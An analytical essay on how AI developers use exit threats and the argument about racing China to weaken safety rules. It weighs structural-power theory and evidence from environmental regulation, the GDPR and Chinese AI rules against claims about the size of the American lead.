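# Competitiveness appeals as a source of AI industry leverage over safety rules

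## What are competitiveness appeals, and why do governments listen to them?

A competitiveness appeal is an argument that a government should drop or weaken a rule because the rule would drive investment, firms or technological leadership elsewhere. Manufacturers and banks have long argued this way against taxes, labor laws and environmental standards. In AI policy debates, the target is usually a safety rule, a legal duty on AI developers meant to prevent serious harm.

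The two main competitiveness appeals are the exit threat and the China argument. An exit threat is a warning, explicit or implied, that a firm will move, withhold investment or stop serving a market if a government adopts a rule. OpenAI came close to making one in a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, when it warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. The China argument is the claim that safety rules at home would let China take the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the claim through AI companies' statements to Washington, including the argument that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The China argument came up again around an AI executive order that the White House postponed in May 2026.

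A firm that threatens to leave has some control over whether the threat comes true, but the China argument is a forecast about what others will do, so people with no stake in an AI company can make it too. Some advocates of strict limits on AI accept much of it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that states will probably agree to prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are also holding back.

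### Power that needs no lobbyist

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with a firm, an organization or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave, but that very easy exit can weaken voice because the people most likely to complain have already left.

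An exit threat is a form of voice that gets its force from the possibility of exit, which explains why a company might make one. To explain why an elected government, which writes the laws, would pay such close attention, political scientists distinguish instrumental power from structural power. Instrumental power is influence that a firm gains through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donating to campaigns and seeking access to officials. Structural power is influence that a firm has because a government depends on its investment, whether or not the firm asks for anything.

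Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). The book partly corrected pluralism, the theory he had helped to found, which holds that policy emerges from bargaining among many competing interest groups. Lindblom now argued that business differs from other interest groups because in a market economy private firms decide how many people have jobs, what gets built and where, while voters hold the government responsible for the results. The government cannot order firms to invest and can only offer inducements such as tax breaks, roads, subsidies and tolerable rules. An official who understands this will consider how business would react to a proposal and scale it back before any company lobbies against it. *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on Lindblom's work, quotes him as writing that such an official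 need not be "bribed, duped, or pressured".

Lindblom's article "The Market as Prison" (1982) argues that many reforms bring on their own punishment, through unemployment or a sluggish economy, without anyone having to organize it. Each firm responds to its own costs by hiring a little less or building somewhere else. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), a political theorist's summary, gives the example of a government that doubles the minimum wage overnight. Plenty of voters might like the idea, but no party that expects to govern would do it, because everyone can foresee the layoffs. The market represses change in this way but does not stop it altogether.

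The essay on Lindblom offers a recent case from outside AI. Tesla built a car factory in Brandenburg, a German state with about two and a half million people and an annual output of about €74 billion. The company invested about €5 billion and promised an initial 12,000 jobs. State officials took on new zoning plans, the clearing of a 300-hectare forest and the relocation of a railway station, and the economy minister posted admiring photographs. Elon Musk complained publicly about German rules, but the ministers needed little persuasion to help. Although the state depended on the investment, its ordinary permit procedures still applied. Environmental reviews and local objections delayed the factory for months, and it opened in March 2022 instead of July 2021.

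Even if dependence influences officials on its own, companies write letters like OpenAI's because officials respond to what they *believe* firms will do, and that belief can be wrong. A legislator who overestimates the risk of departure gives a firm more power than its real options justify, and one who never considers the risk gives the firm less. A competitiveness appeal is therefore instrumental in the sense that it is a deliberate act, meant to make officials notice or exaggerate a structural fact. Its effect is hard to isolate. When a government softens a rule after a warning, the cause may be the warning, the work of lobbyists, or a calculation that officials would have made anyway.

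### The objection that business often loses

Pluralists disliked Lindblom's argument from the start. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* names the political scientist David Vogel as a prominent critic of the argument's structuralism. If governments always depend on business, business should nearly always win, but it doesn't. Mark Smith studied well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. American Affairs reports that he found the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

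Lindblom conceded that firms do not always get their way. He wrote that they "get a great deal", and that recession or stagnation follows when they do not get enough. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky likened this to Catch-22, because democracy suffers if business wins and the economy suffers if it loses. The concession also makes the theory hard to test, since both a business victory and a business defeat followed by a weak year for the economy count as confirmation.

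Later scholars kept the idea of structural power but stopped treating it as constant. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, admits that older work struggled to square the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business lost, and treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies that favor some companies over others. On this view, a firm has more power when it can relocate cheaply and when the issue is what Culpepper calls "quiet politics", a technical matter that few voters follow. The Chamber of Commerce in Smith's work mostly fought over issues that drew public attention, which may be why it lost so often. A war or a slump can also change what a government needs from firms and how much it can give them.

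Firms also depend on governments, because states regulate access to the markets firms want. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) gives the example of banking. The largest banks in the American market make most of their money there, so they need the goodwill of American authorities as much as the authorities need them.

This is a good reply, but it makes the theory less simple. Lindblom's version predicted deference everywhere, while the revised version predicts it where leaving costs firms little, few voters are watching and the government has little to withhold. A reader therefore has to check those conditions in each case before concluding anything from a warning.

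### Which rules, and who argues over them

"Regulation" covers duties of very different weight, and much confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one thing. The safety rules at issue run roughly from light to heavy:

- **Published safety plans.** A developer writes down how it will detect and handle dangerous abilities in its models, and makes the document public.
- **Incident reports.** The developer tells a public authority when something goes seriously wrong.
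- **Testing.** The developer checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Outside audits.** An independent body checks whether the developer does what it has promised.
- **Approval before release.** A regulator can refuse to let a model onto the market.

Most proposals apply these duties only to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which laws usually define by the computing power or money used to build them. The duties differ widely in how much they affect competitiveness. A company that spends billions on a model will barely notice the expense of publishing a plan, but a six-month approval process could matter a great deal when rivals release new models every few months. A competitiveness appeal can therefore be reasonable against licensing but absurd against incident reporting.

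The companies differ as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI as the firms that dominate American model development. Safety rules would apply directly to these developers. They build computing capacity or rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell to all of them and care about export rules at least as much as rules on models. Investors want growth, and they now include a wider range of institutions. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes infrastructure funds, property trusts, private equity, banks and private lenders putting money into data centers.

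*The Closing Window* predicts that developers will lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders got where they are by believing in the upside of advanced AI. This prediction about incentives doesn't imply insincerity, since an executive can profit from the China argument and also believe it. Companies also don't always ask for less government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proposed that federal agencies build the capacity to assess powerful AI systems quickly.

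The governments involved are national governments, the European Union and, in the United States, the states, which can write their own safety laws. California matters most because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Preemption, in which a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject, is therefore important. It can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. A ceiling with few federal requirements would remove state safety rules and put almost nothing in their place.

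Federal preemption also changes which appeal is useful. A firm can plausibly tell California that it might move to Texas, but the threat loses most of its force if both states are under the same federal rule. The argument about competition with China works better against national rules. It is a weak objection to one state's paperwork unless someone adds that fifty sets of paperwork would slow the whole country, which is the usual case for preemption.

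### How far the American economy leans on AI

Lindblom's official watches jobs, growth and investment, and in late 2026 a good deal of what an American official would see there comes from AI. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government raised its first estimate of 3.4% because of stronger business investment, driven by the AI buildout and software, and stronger consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment was already growing at an annual rate of 37.4% (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). President Trump brought up the growth figures with reporters on his way to a rally, saying "The country is doing unbelievably well," which illustrates Lindblom's premise.

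Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would be more than the five firms' combined operating cash flow for the first time, which is why outside lenders are now involved. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, larger relative to the economy than the canal, railroad or highway booms.

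*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) adds evidence from the stock market, business investment and construction. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982, but private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Construction spending, excluding homes, data centers and power projects, dropped 13% in a year after adjusting for costs, and factory building dropped 22%. With so much other construction shrinking, AI can look to a governor or a senator like the only industry still building.

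The boom itself caused part of that picture. Rainey writes that data centers crowded out home building, which fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, while Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames high mortgage rates. Furman's account connects the two explanations, because AI spending adds demand to an economy already near full employment, which raises interest rates and hurts housing.

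These numbers describe gross spending, which overstates what the country would lose without it. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not add to GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, the negative contribution from imports of computers and chips roughly offset the positive contribution from investment in computers and software. This comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which is mostly domestic. Furman ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Data center spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, about one percentage point of it imported equipment. In the model, the buildout raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 point. With the stock market boom included, the figures rise to 0.6% and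 0.3 points.

Some estimates are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His number is a contribution to a growth rate and Furman's is a change in the level of GDP, so they conflict less than they seem to. Furman's is the better guide to how much the economy depends on AI, because it estimates what the economy would look like without the boom, though he warns that it is one model and not the definitive truth. In that model, an end to the buildout along with the loss of the AI stock gains would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter point the year after. That would be unpleasant for a government, but well short of a recession. Furman sees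 a larger risk in share prices, where officials have more reason to worry. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labor market and on productivity have been small so far.

Both appeals depend on how investment would respond to a safety rule, which none of these figures measures. A large industry would not necessarily cut or move its investment because of a new rule. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that reliable power, transmission capacity and suitable sites have become as important to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. A duty to test a model or report an incident does not change the availability of power, transmission or sites. A rule burdensome enough to cut developers' expected earnings could still reduce their demand for data centers, but the growth figures don't show how burdensome it would have to be.

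## When is a threat to leave believable?

When a developer threatens to leave over a safety rule, outsiders can't fully check its claims about its own costs. But officials can learn a good deal from the text of the rule, which determines what the company would escape by leaving. A firm can escape a location rule by moving, because the rule applies only to firms with offices, plants or staff in the territory. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells in the territory, so a firm that moves its head office elsewhere must still comply if it keeps selling there.

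### What a firm gains by going

Suppose a state requires every AI developer with a laboratory inside its borders to pay for outside audits. The figures here and below are illustrative. The audits and the delays they cause would cost one company $30 million a year. It plans ten years ahead, so the rule costs it $300 million, ignoring interest. Moving would cost $200 million, including new offices, a few months of lost work and the loss of people who would quit. Leaving would save the company $100 million, so its threat is believable. If half the research team would refuse to go, moving might cost $500 million, and the company would stay and pay for the audits even if it had threatened to leave. It would also stay if the rule only required it to publish a safety plan, at perhaps $1 million a year.

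Suppose the same company faces the same $30 million bill, but the rule covers any developer that sells in the state. Moving the laboratory would cost $200 million and wouldn't exempt the company. It could avoid the rule only by giving up its sales there, which would make sense only if compliance cost more than the profit from those sales. If that profit is $400 million a year, the bill would have to be more than thirteen times as large. A small competitor that earns $10 million from the same market and faces the same bill would withdraw. A market-access rule with fixed costs therefore tends to drive out small sellers and keep large ones, which is one reason to limit safety rules to frontier models.

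SB 1047 would have covered developers doing business in California wherever they had their offices, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving engineers to another state. Firms do sometimes leave a market, as Uber left Austin in 2016, but they lose their customers there.

The calculation is less clear when a rule carries large penalties. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, fines can reach 4% of a firm's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $800 million, twice the yearly profit in the example. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that fine each year adds $40 million to the expected yearly cost of staying. If the rule's wording is unclear, a company can sincerely believe that it is safer to stay out, at least until regulators clarify it.

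A firm can also withdraw one product and keep selling the rest, which costs it much less than leaving. And it may accept losses in one market to discourage other governments from copying the rule. That motive is strongest in a small jurisdiction, where the firm has little revenue to lose.

### Why a bluff can work

A government that cares only about results should give way when the expected loss from a firm's exit is larger than the value of the rule. The expected loss is the probability that the firm leaves multiplied by the damage if it does. If the firm's departure would cost the state $500 million in wages and taxes, and the state values the harm the rule prevents at $100 million, the state should drop the rule when the chance of departure is above one in five.

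The company knows whether moving would cost it $200 million or $500 million, but the official doesn't. The company can send the same alarming letter in either case, because a letter costs little to send. If one in ten companies that write such letters would leave, the expected loss from keeping the rule is $50 million and the rule should stand. An official who guesses one in three puts the loss at about $167 million and gives up a rule worth keeping. This uncertainty also hurts honest companies, which have no easy way to distinguish their letters from a bluffer's.

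A threat to leave is more believable when the company has done something that would be expensive if it were bluffing, such as signing a lease in another state or telling investors about a planned move in a filing where false statements carry legal liability. The company's existing practices are also evidence. A developer that already publishes a safety plan voluntarily can't plausibly claim that a requirement to publish one would make it leave.

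The official can also soften the rule instead of keeping or dropping it. If the state required audits every second year, the cost to the company in the example would fall to about $150 million over the decade, less than the $200 million cost of moving. The company would stay, and the state would keep half its audits. An accurate warning can improve a law in this way. But an official who believes a bluff can make the same concession, so a softened law is poor evidence that the warning was true.

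Public attention also changes the bargain. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) studies fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got their way because politicians relied on business for expertise and lost no votes by deferring to it, and he predicted that this influence falls when an issue becomes prominent. In the terms used here, attention makes the rule more valuable to elected officials and brings in journalists and independent experts who may test the company's cost figures. The prediction is less secure when voters focus on possible layoffs. A town that expects to lose its main employer may press its representatives harder than the employer does.

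### Rivalry between jurisdictions

A company's threat to leave is believable only if it has somewhere to go, and other governments may be eager to take it in. Suppose two neighboring states each score 100 if both have strict rules and 60 if both have lax ones. If only one relaxes its rules, it attracts investment and scores 130, while its neighbor drops to 40. Each state does better by relaxing, whatever the other does, so both end up at 60 though both would prefer 100. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Jia, Jin and Wagman, economists who studied the GDPR, suspect that privacy law works similarly, with each country better off with lax rules even where a common strict standard would serve them all better.

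American air pollution policy before 1970 fits the pattern. States were in charge, and few found it in their interest to be strict with their own polluters, as the economist Michael Greenstone recounts in a study discussed below. Congress responded by setting national air quality standards.

Rivalry can also raise standards. David Vogel, the political scientist who criticized Lindblom's theory, coined the term "California effect" for the spread of strict Californian rules to other places. In a radio report by Ma and Woods (2022), *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, he gave car emissions as the main example and also cited rules on appliances, hazardous-material labels and building codes. California has too many drivers for carmakers to abandon the state. Once they have designed a car to meet its standard, they would often rather sell that car everywhere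 than build two versions, and they have less reason to fight the same standard in other states. Federal law helped the car standards spread by allowing other states to adopt them in place of the national ones.

Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, found a similar pattern abroad. Across 129 countries over twenty years, poor countries as well as rich ones adopted car emission standards, which Saikawa attributes to their efforts to stay competitive in export markets. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, studied the cost of complying with pollution rules in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on the others. The two results can be reconciled because a car standard is a market-access rule that applies to whatever a manufacturer sells in the state, while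 much of the spending on pollution control goes into factories, which a company can build in another state.

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes the same process on a global scale, with the European Union as the source. Bradford argues that one jurisdiction's rules become everybody's under five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It also has to regulate something that can't move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can. Finally, the firm's product or conduct must be hard to split by region, so that following the strictest rule everywhere is cheaper than keeping several versions.

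Some AI safety rules meet the last condition better than others. A company can disable or delay a feature in Europe alone, and it can label chatbots in one country but not another. But tests for dangerous abilities are run on the model itself, so one good set of tests serves every market. A testing requirement in one large market could therefore have effects well beyond it. Whether the EU's AI Act will have such effects is disputed. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts supporters' hope that the Act will set the global standard with a more modest view, in which the Act is one of several approaches and regulators learn from each other.

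### How often rules have moved industry

Dechezlepretre and Sato (2017), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, reviewed decades of research on whether environmental rules drive industry away. They concluded that the rules can have statistically significant adverse effects on trade, jobs, productivity and plant location in the short run, mainly in a small group of industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small next to general trends in production. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites this review in arguing that regulation slows innovation very little. But the review also found that the benefits of cleaner technology do not appear large enough to cover what the rules cost the regulated firms.

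*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) gives the best-known estimate of a large effect. Under the Clean Air Act, a county whose air exceeded the national limit for a pollutant became a "nonattainment" county, where plants emitting that pollutant faced tougher rules. Greenstone linked these designations to 1.75 million plant records from the manufacturing censuses of 1967 to 1987. This let him compare polluting plants in nonattainment counties with polluting plants elsewhere and with clean plants in the same county. The second comparison helps separate the effect of the rules from that of a local recession, which hits clean and polluting plants alike.

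From 1972 to 1987, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output (in 1987 dollars) relative to other counties. The job estimate equals about 3.4% of American manufacturing employment, but its margin of error runs from roughly 118,000 to more than a million. Greenstone warned that it probably overstates the national loss. If a company moves 100 jobs from a strict county to a lenient one, the gap between the two counties grows by 200 jobs, although the country has lost none.

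Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured this double counting in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*. Using confidential census data and a longer horizon, they found that employment at regulated plants fell 26% over about twenty years relative to unregulated plants. They then used a model of trade between regions to separate real losses from relocation, and estimated that 45% of the gap was growth in places without the strict rules and that the total output of polluting industries fell by only 1.3%. About 40% of the shift took place within companies, which expanded their own plants in lenient counties. They suggest that these figures may be an upper limit for moves between countries, since production moves more easily within a country.

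How easily a firm can find a lenient place nearby also seems to matter. *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy* (Cropper, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the government's official designations, which earlier researchers had approximated from pollution monitors. It found a loss of about 500,000 jobs, close to Greenstone's estimate, but all of it came after 1978. Until then the government had designated whole regions, and two-thirds of counties were out of compliance with the main dust and soot standard. In 1978 it began to judge counties one by one, and the number out of compliance fell from 2,069 to 433. Congress had also just tightened the rules for new plants, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. It is at least plausible that companies moved more once they had many unregulated counties to choose from.

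In Greenstone's results, plants that stayed open throughout a period lost ground about as much as the full sample, so much of the damage came from slower growth at existing sites rather than from visible exits. The rules in these studies were also expensive. After 1977, a company that wanted to build a large plant in a strict county had to install the cleanest available equipment regardless of cost and pay other local polluters to cut their emissions. Even so, the effect on national output was modest. Europe's carbon market was gentler. According to the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, it cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, with economic effects that were either insignificant or positive. Governments gave away most of the permits in those years, which protected firms from much of the cost.

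### What the GDPR did to investment and apps

Privacy law is a closer comparison for AI than factory pollution rules, because it regulates software companies and applies to anyone handling EU residents' data, wherever they are based. A company cannot escape it by moving its head office out of Europe, so on the simple model, Europe should have lost few firms because of the GDPR.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They found 26.1% fewer monthly deals in EU ventures relative to American ones. The drop was larger for ventures that depended on data (about 31%) and for early-stage deals (34%), according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. Deals fell most among investors from outside the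 EU, by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for investors from the venture's own country.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a later study that also compared industries by their exposure to data rules, supports the same conclusion. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison group.

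This evidence counts against the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows toward regulated markets. It also shows that the simple model is incomplete, because a market-access rule can weaken local firms even though no firm escapes it by moving. A European startup usually finds its first customers at home, so it has to comply from the start, while an American startup can put off entering Europe until it is bigger. The effect may be overstated, though. As with the Clean Air Act, money that moved from a European venture to an American one counts twice in the comparison. The data also end within about a year and a half of the law's start, when uncertainty about enforcement was greatest.

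The most dramatic estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It reports that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Many apps earn very little, so this is roughly what the worked example predicts for small sellers with a fixed compliance bill.

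Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many of those apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was already removing apps that broke its privacy rules. Apple's store, which served European users under the same law, had no comparable drop. The timing also conflicts with the app study's theory, under which existing apps leave when the law takes effect, not before. Google's store had already lost about half a million apps by the end of April 2018, weeks before the law applied.

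The critics accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, and a survey of 650 German developers in the original study supports this. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Those answers don't depend on Google's purge, and they leave out developers who had quit. The law very likely pushed out some apps, but the one-third figure is too high to rely on.

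### What holds AI developers in place

A frontier developer's most important asset is a fairly small number of researchers. Many of them live around San Francisco, where they have friends, partners, children in school and plenty of other potential employers. California courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements, the contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so an engineer who doesn't want to move to Texas can take a job with a competitor nearby. Losing these people may be a developer's biggest loss from moving, and it is hard for an official to estimate.

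Customers also make it harder for a company to leave. A developer can put its head office anywhere, but it can't take its American or European buyers along, so it can't easily escape a rule that a large economy applies to everyone who sells there. A company with little revenue in that economy has much less to lose by leaving, and one that gives its model away may have no sales there to protect.

Before building a data center, a company can compare dozens of sites, though power supply narrows the choice, and a governor who wants the project knows this. After construction, the advantage shifts to the government, because nobody can move the building or its grid connection. Economists call this shift the obsolescing bargain, a term Raymond Vernon used for mines and oil fields. A company's threat to build its next data center elsewhere is therefore more believable than a threat to move an existing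 one.

A developer can rarely escape a safety rule by moving its computers. A duty to test a model or report an incident normally depends on who develops the model and where it is sold, so it still applies if the model is trained in another state. Putting a data center elsewhere would hurt the state that passed the rule, but it would also hurt the company if the original site was the best one. A company could, however, avoid a rule that applied only to training runs inside the state by renting computers in another state.

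Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether companies actually move is indirect, partly because the laws are so new. The closest is the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), which covers digital technology, biotechnology and clean technology. It cites an estimate that about 10% of the EU's fast-growing young companies relocate abroad, some 85% of them to the United States. Interviewers contacted 440 companies and used 71 interviews with founders and executives. Access to markets and funding was the main reason for moving. Founders also often said they wanted more flexible regulation, and they complained that rules differ between member states.

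All 71 companies kept part of their business in the EU, generally their engineers and researchers. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell that reassured investors and clients. Europe still loses something when ownership and strategic decisions move abroad, but less than the word "relocation" suggests. The interviews are also biased, because they were with people who had chosen to go, and founders asked for policy advice have good reason to recommend lighter rules. The bank did not test the founders' opinions or separate safety rules from the labor, tax and company laws they also wanted changed.

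*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, examines stock returns around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns, and the difference was greater for high-risk AI. Investors apparently expected experience with European regulators to be an advantage. Firms with that experience later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors had less experience. The study compares companies' stock returns with each other, so it can't show whether the Act raised or lowered the value of AI firms as a whole.

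## When does the argument about losing a race to China hold?

In June 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor who had served as President Trump's "AI czar", told an interviewer, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Sacks was arguing against going further and creating "an FDA for AI", which would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

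His conclusion follows only if four claims are true:

1. The rule slows American developers by an amount that matters.
2. Nothing slows Chinese developers by as much.
3. The lost time changes which country leads, and the change lasts.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule prevents.

The answers differ from rule to rule, so the argument has to start from a particular one.

### What a review costs the leader

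Sacks's estimated lead is 180 to 270 days, counting thirty days to a month. A 90-day review before release would use up a third to a half of it, which makes that review look like a serious handicap, while a 30-day review would use up a ninth to a sixth.

But the calculation assumes that a developer stops work while it waits. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and, without a review, would release three of them in months 0, 4 and 8. If the government reviews each model for three months while the company works on the next, the releases come in months 3, 7 and 11, and the delay stays at three months. If the law made the company stop work until it had approval, the releases would come in months 3, 10 and 17. The third model would then be nine months late, which would use up all of Sacks's lead.

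A company that keeps working during a three-month release review still earns nothing from the finished model, which hurts if it is paying for data centers with borrowed money. A Chinese competitor may also win customers during the delay. But the delay slows some copying too, because competitors learn from released models, partly by training their own systems on the outputs. The company's own researchers can keep using the model during the review, which protects its lead but also means that the review does little about dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

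Evidence on how much rules slow technology companies comes mostly from laws other than AI safety rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. That equals a year's work by 355 engineers, but only roughly half a percent of Meta's workforce of about 70,000. The law also requires platforms to change their products, a much heavier demand than publishing a safety plan.

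Gilad Abiri, the Peking University law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks that well-designed rules slow development only a little and can even speed it up. Some of the evidence for this is weak. IBM reported that common data standards more than halved the time it spends clearing data for use, but this is the company's account of its own practices and has little to do with safety testing. Firms that completed a British regulator's trial scheme for financial products attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but firms good enough to finish the scheme might have done well anyway.

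Medicines are a better example. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law required drug companies to pay fees that fund reviewers, and later reforms added faster procedures. Staffing and deadlines clearly have a large effect on review times. But 9.9 months is still longer than the whole lead Sacks described, so his objection to a literal FDA for AI is reasonable, though it is much weaker against a 30-day review.

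### China has rules of its own

China reviews AI models before release, although ITIF writes that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public to file their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

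The review has sometimes been slow. Abiri reports that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for about six months, twice as long as the 90-day review in the example above. The process then sped up. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Once the paperwork became standard, most leading models passed review in weeks.

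Beijing has also been careful not to slow its companies too much. It dropped a requirement in an earlier draft of the 2023 rules that all such services be licensed. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri cites, argues that this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The final rules cover only services for the public, so a laboratory can develop a model without waiting for approval. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, adds that the rules don't cover changes made after release. Hajdari also says that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capability.

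Chinese companies already face review before release, so a short American review would put American companies in roughly the same position. A duty to test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks is harder to compare. Much of the Chinese process concerns political content, so this duty could be a burden that Chinese rivals don't share. An American market-access rule would bind a Chinese company that sells its model in the United States, but it would do little to restrict a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free for anyone to download.

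Sacks and others also describe China as a competitor in a race, but several researchers doubt that its government is racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, focuses on using AI in industry and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In its latest five-year plan, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" toward general AI, and it has not gathered the country's computing power into one large project.

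Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, makes the fullest version of this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd if it believes it is in such a race.

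Public plans are limited evidence about what a secretive government wants, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. More importantly, the China argument doesn't depend on a state plan, because a Chinese company can catch up with American ones for ordinary commercial reasons. Ó hÉigeartaigh provides strong evidence against the idea that Beijing is about to seize permanent dominance through AI, but much weaker evidence on whether Chinese companies would gain ground if American ones slowed down.

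### How big the lead is, and whether it can last

Much of the evidence on the American lead comes from the Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The next edition put the lead at 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026, according to Hajdari. If those are Arena points, as they appear to be, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

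In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). It also outranked another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on general text and cost about 40% less. Sacks called this "concerning" and blamed proposals to require approval before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. The release is weak evidence for his view, because Moonshot caught up while American developers faced no federal approval requirement, so something other than regulation was closing the gap. American companies have since released stronger models, and in December 2026 the best Chinese ones were still some months behind.

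None of these figures converts neatly into a lead in months. Votes measure what people like, and two models with similar votes can differ widely in their ability to do research or find security flaws. Laboratories also have models they haven't released.

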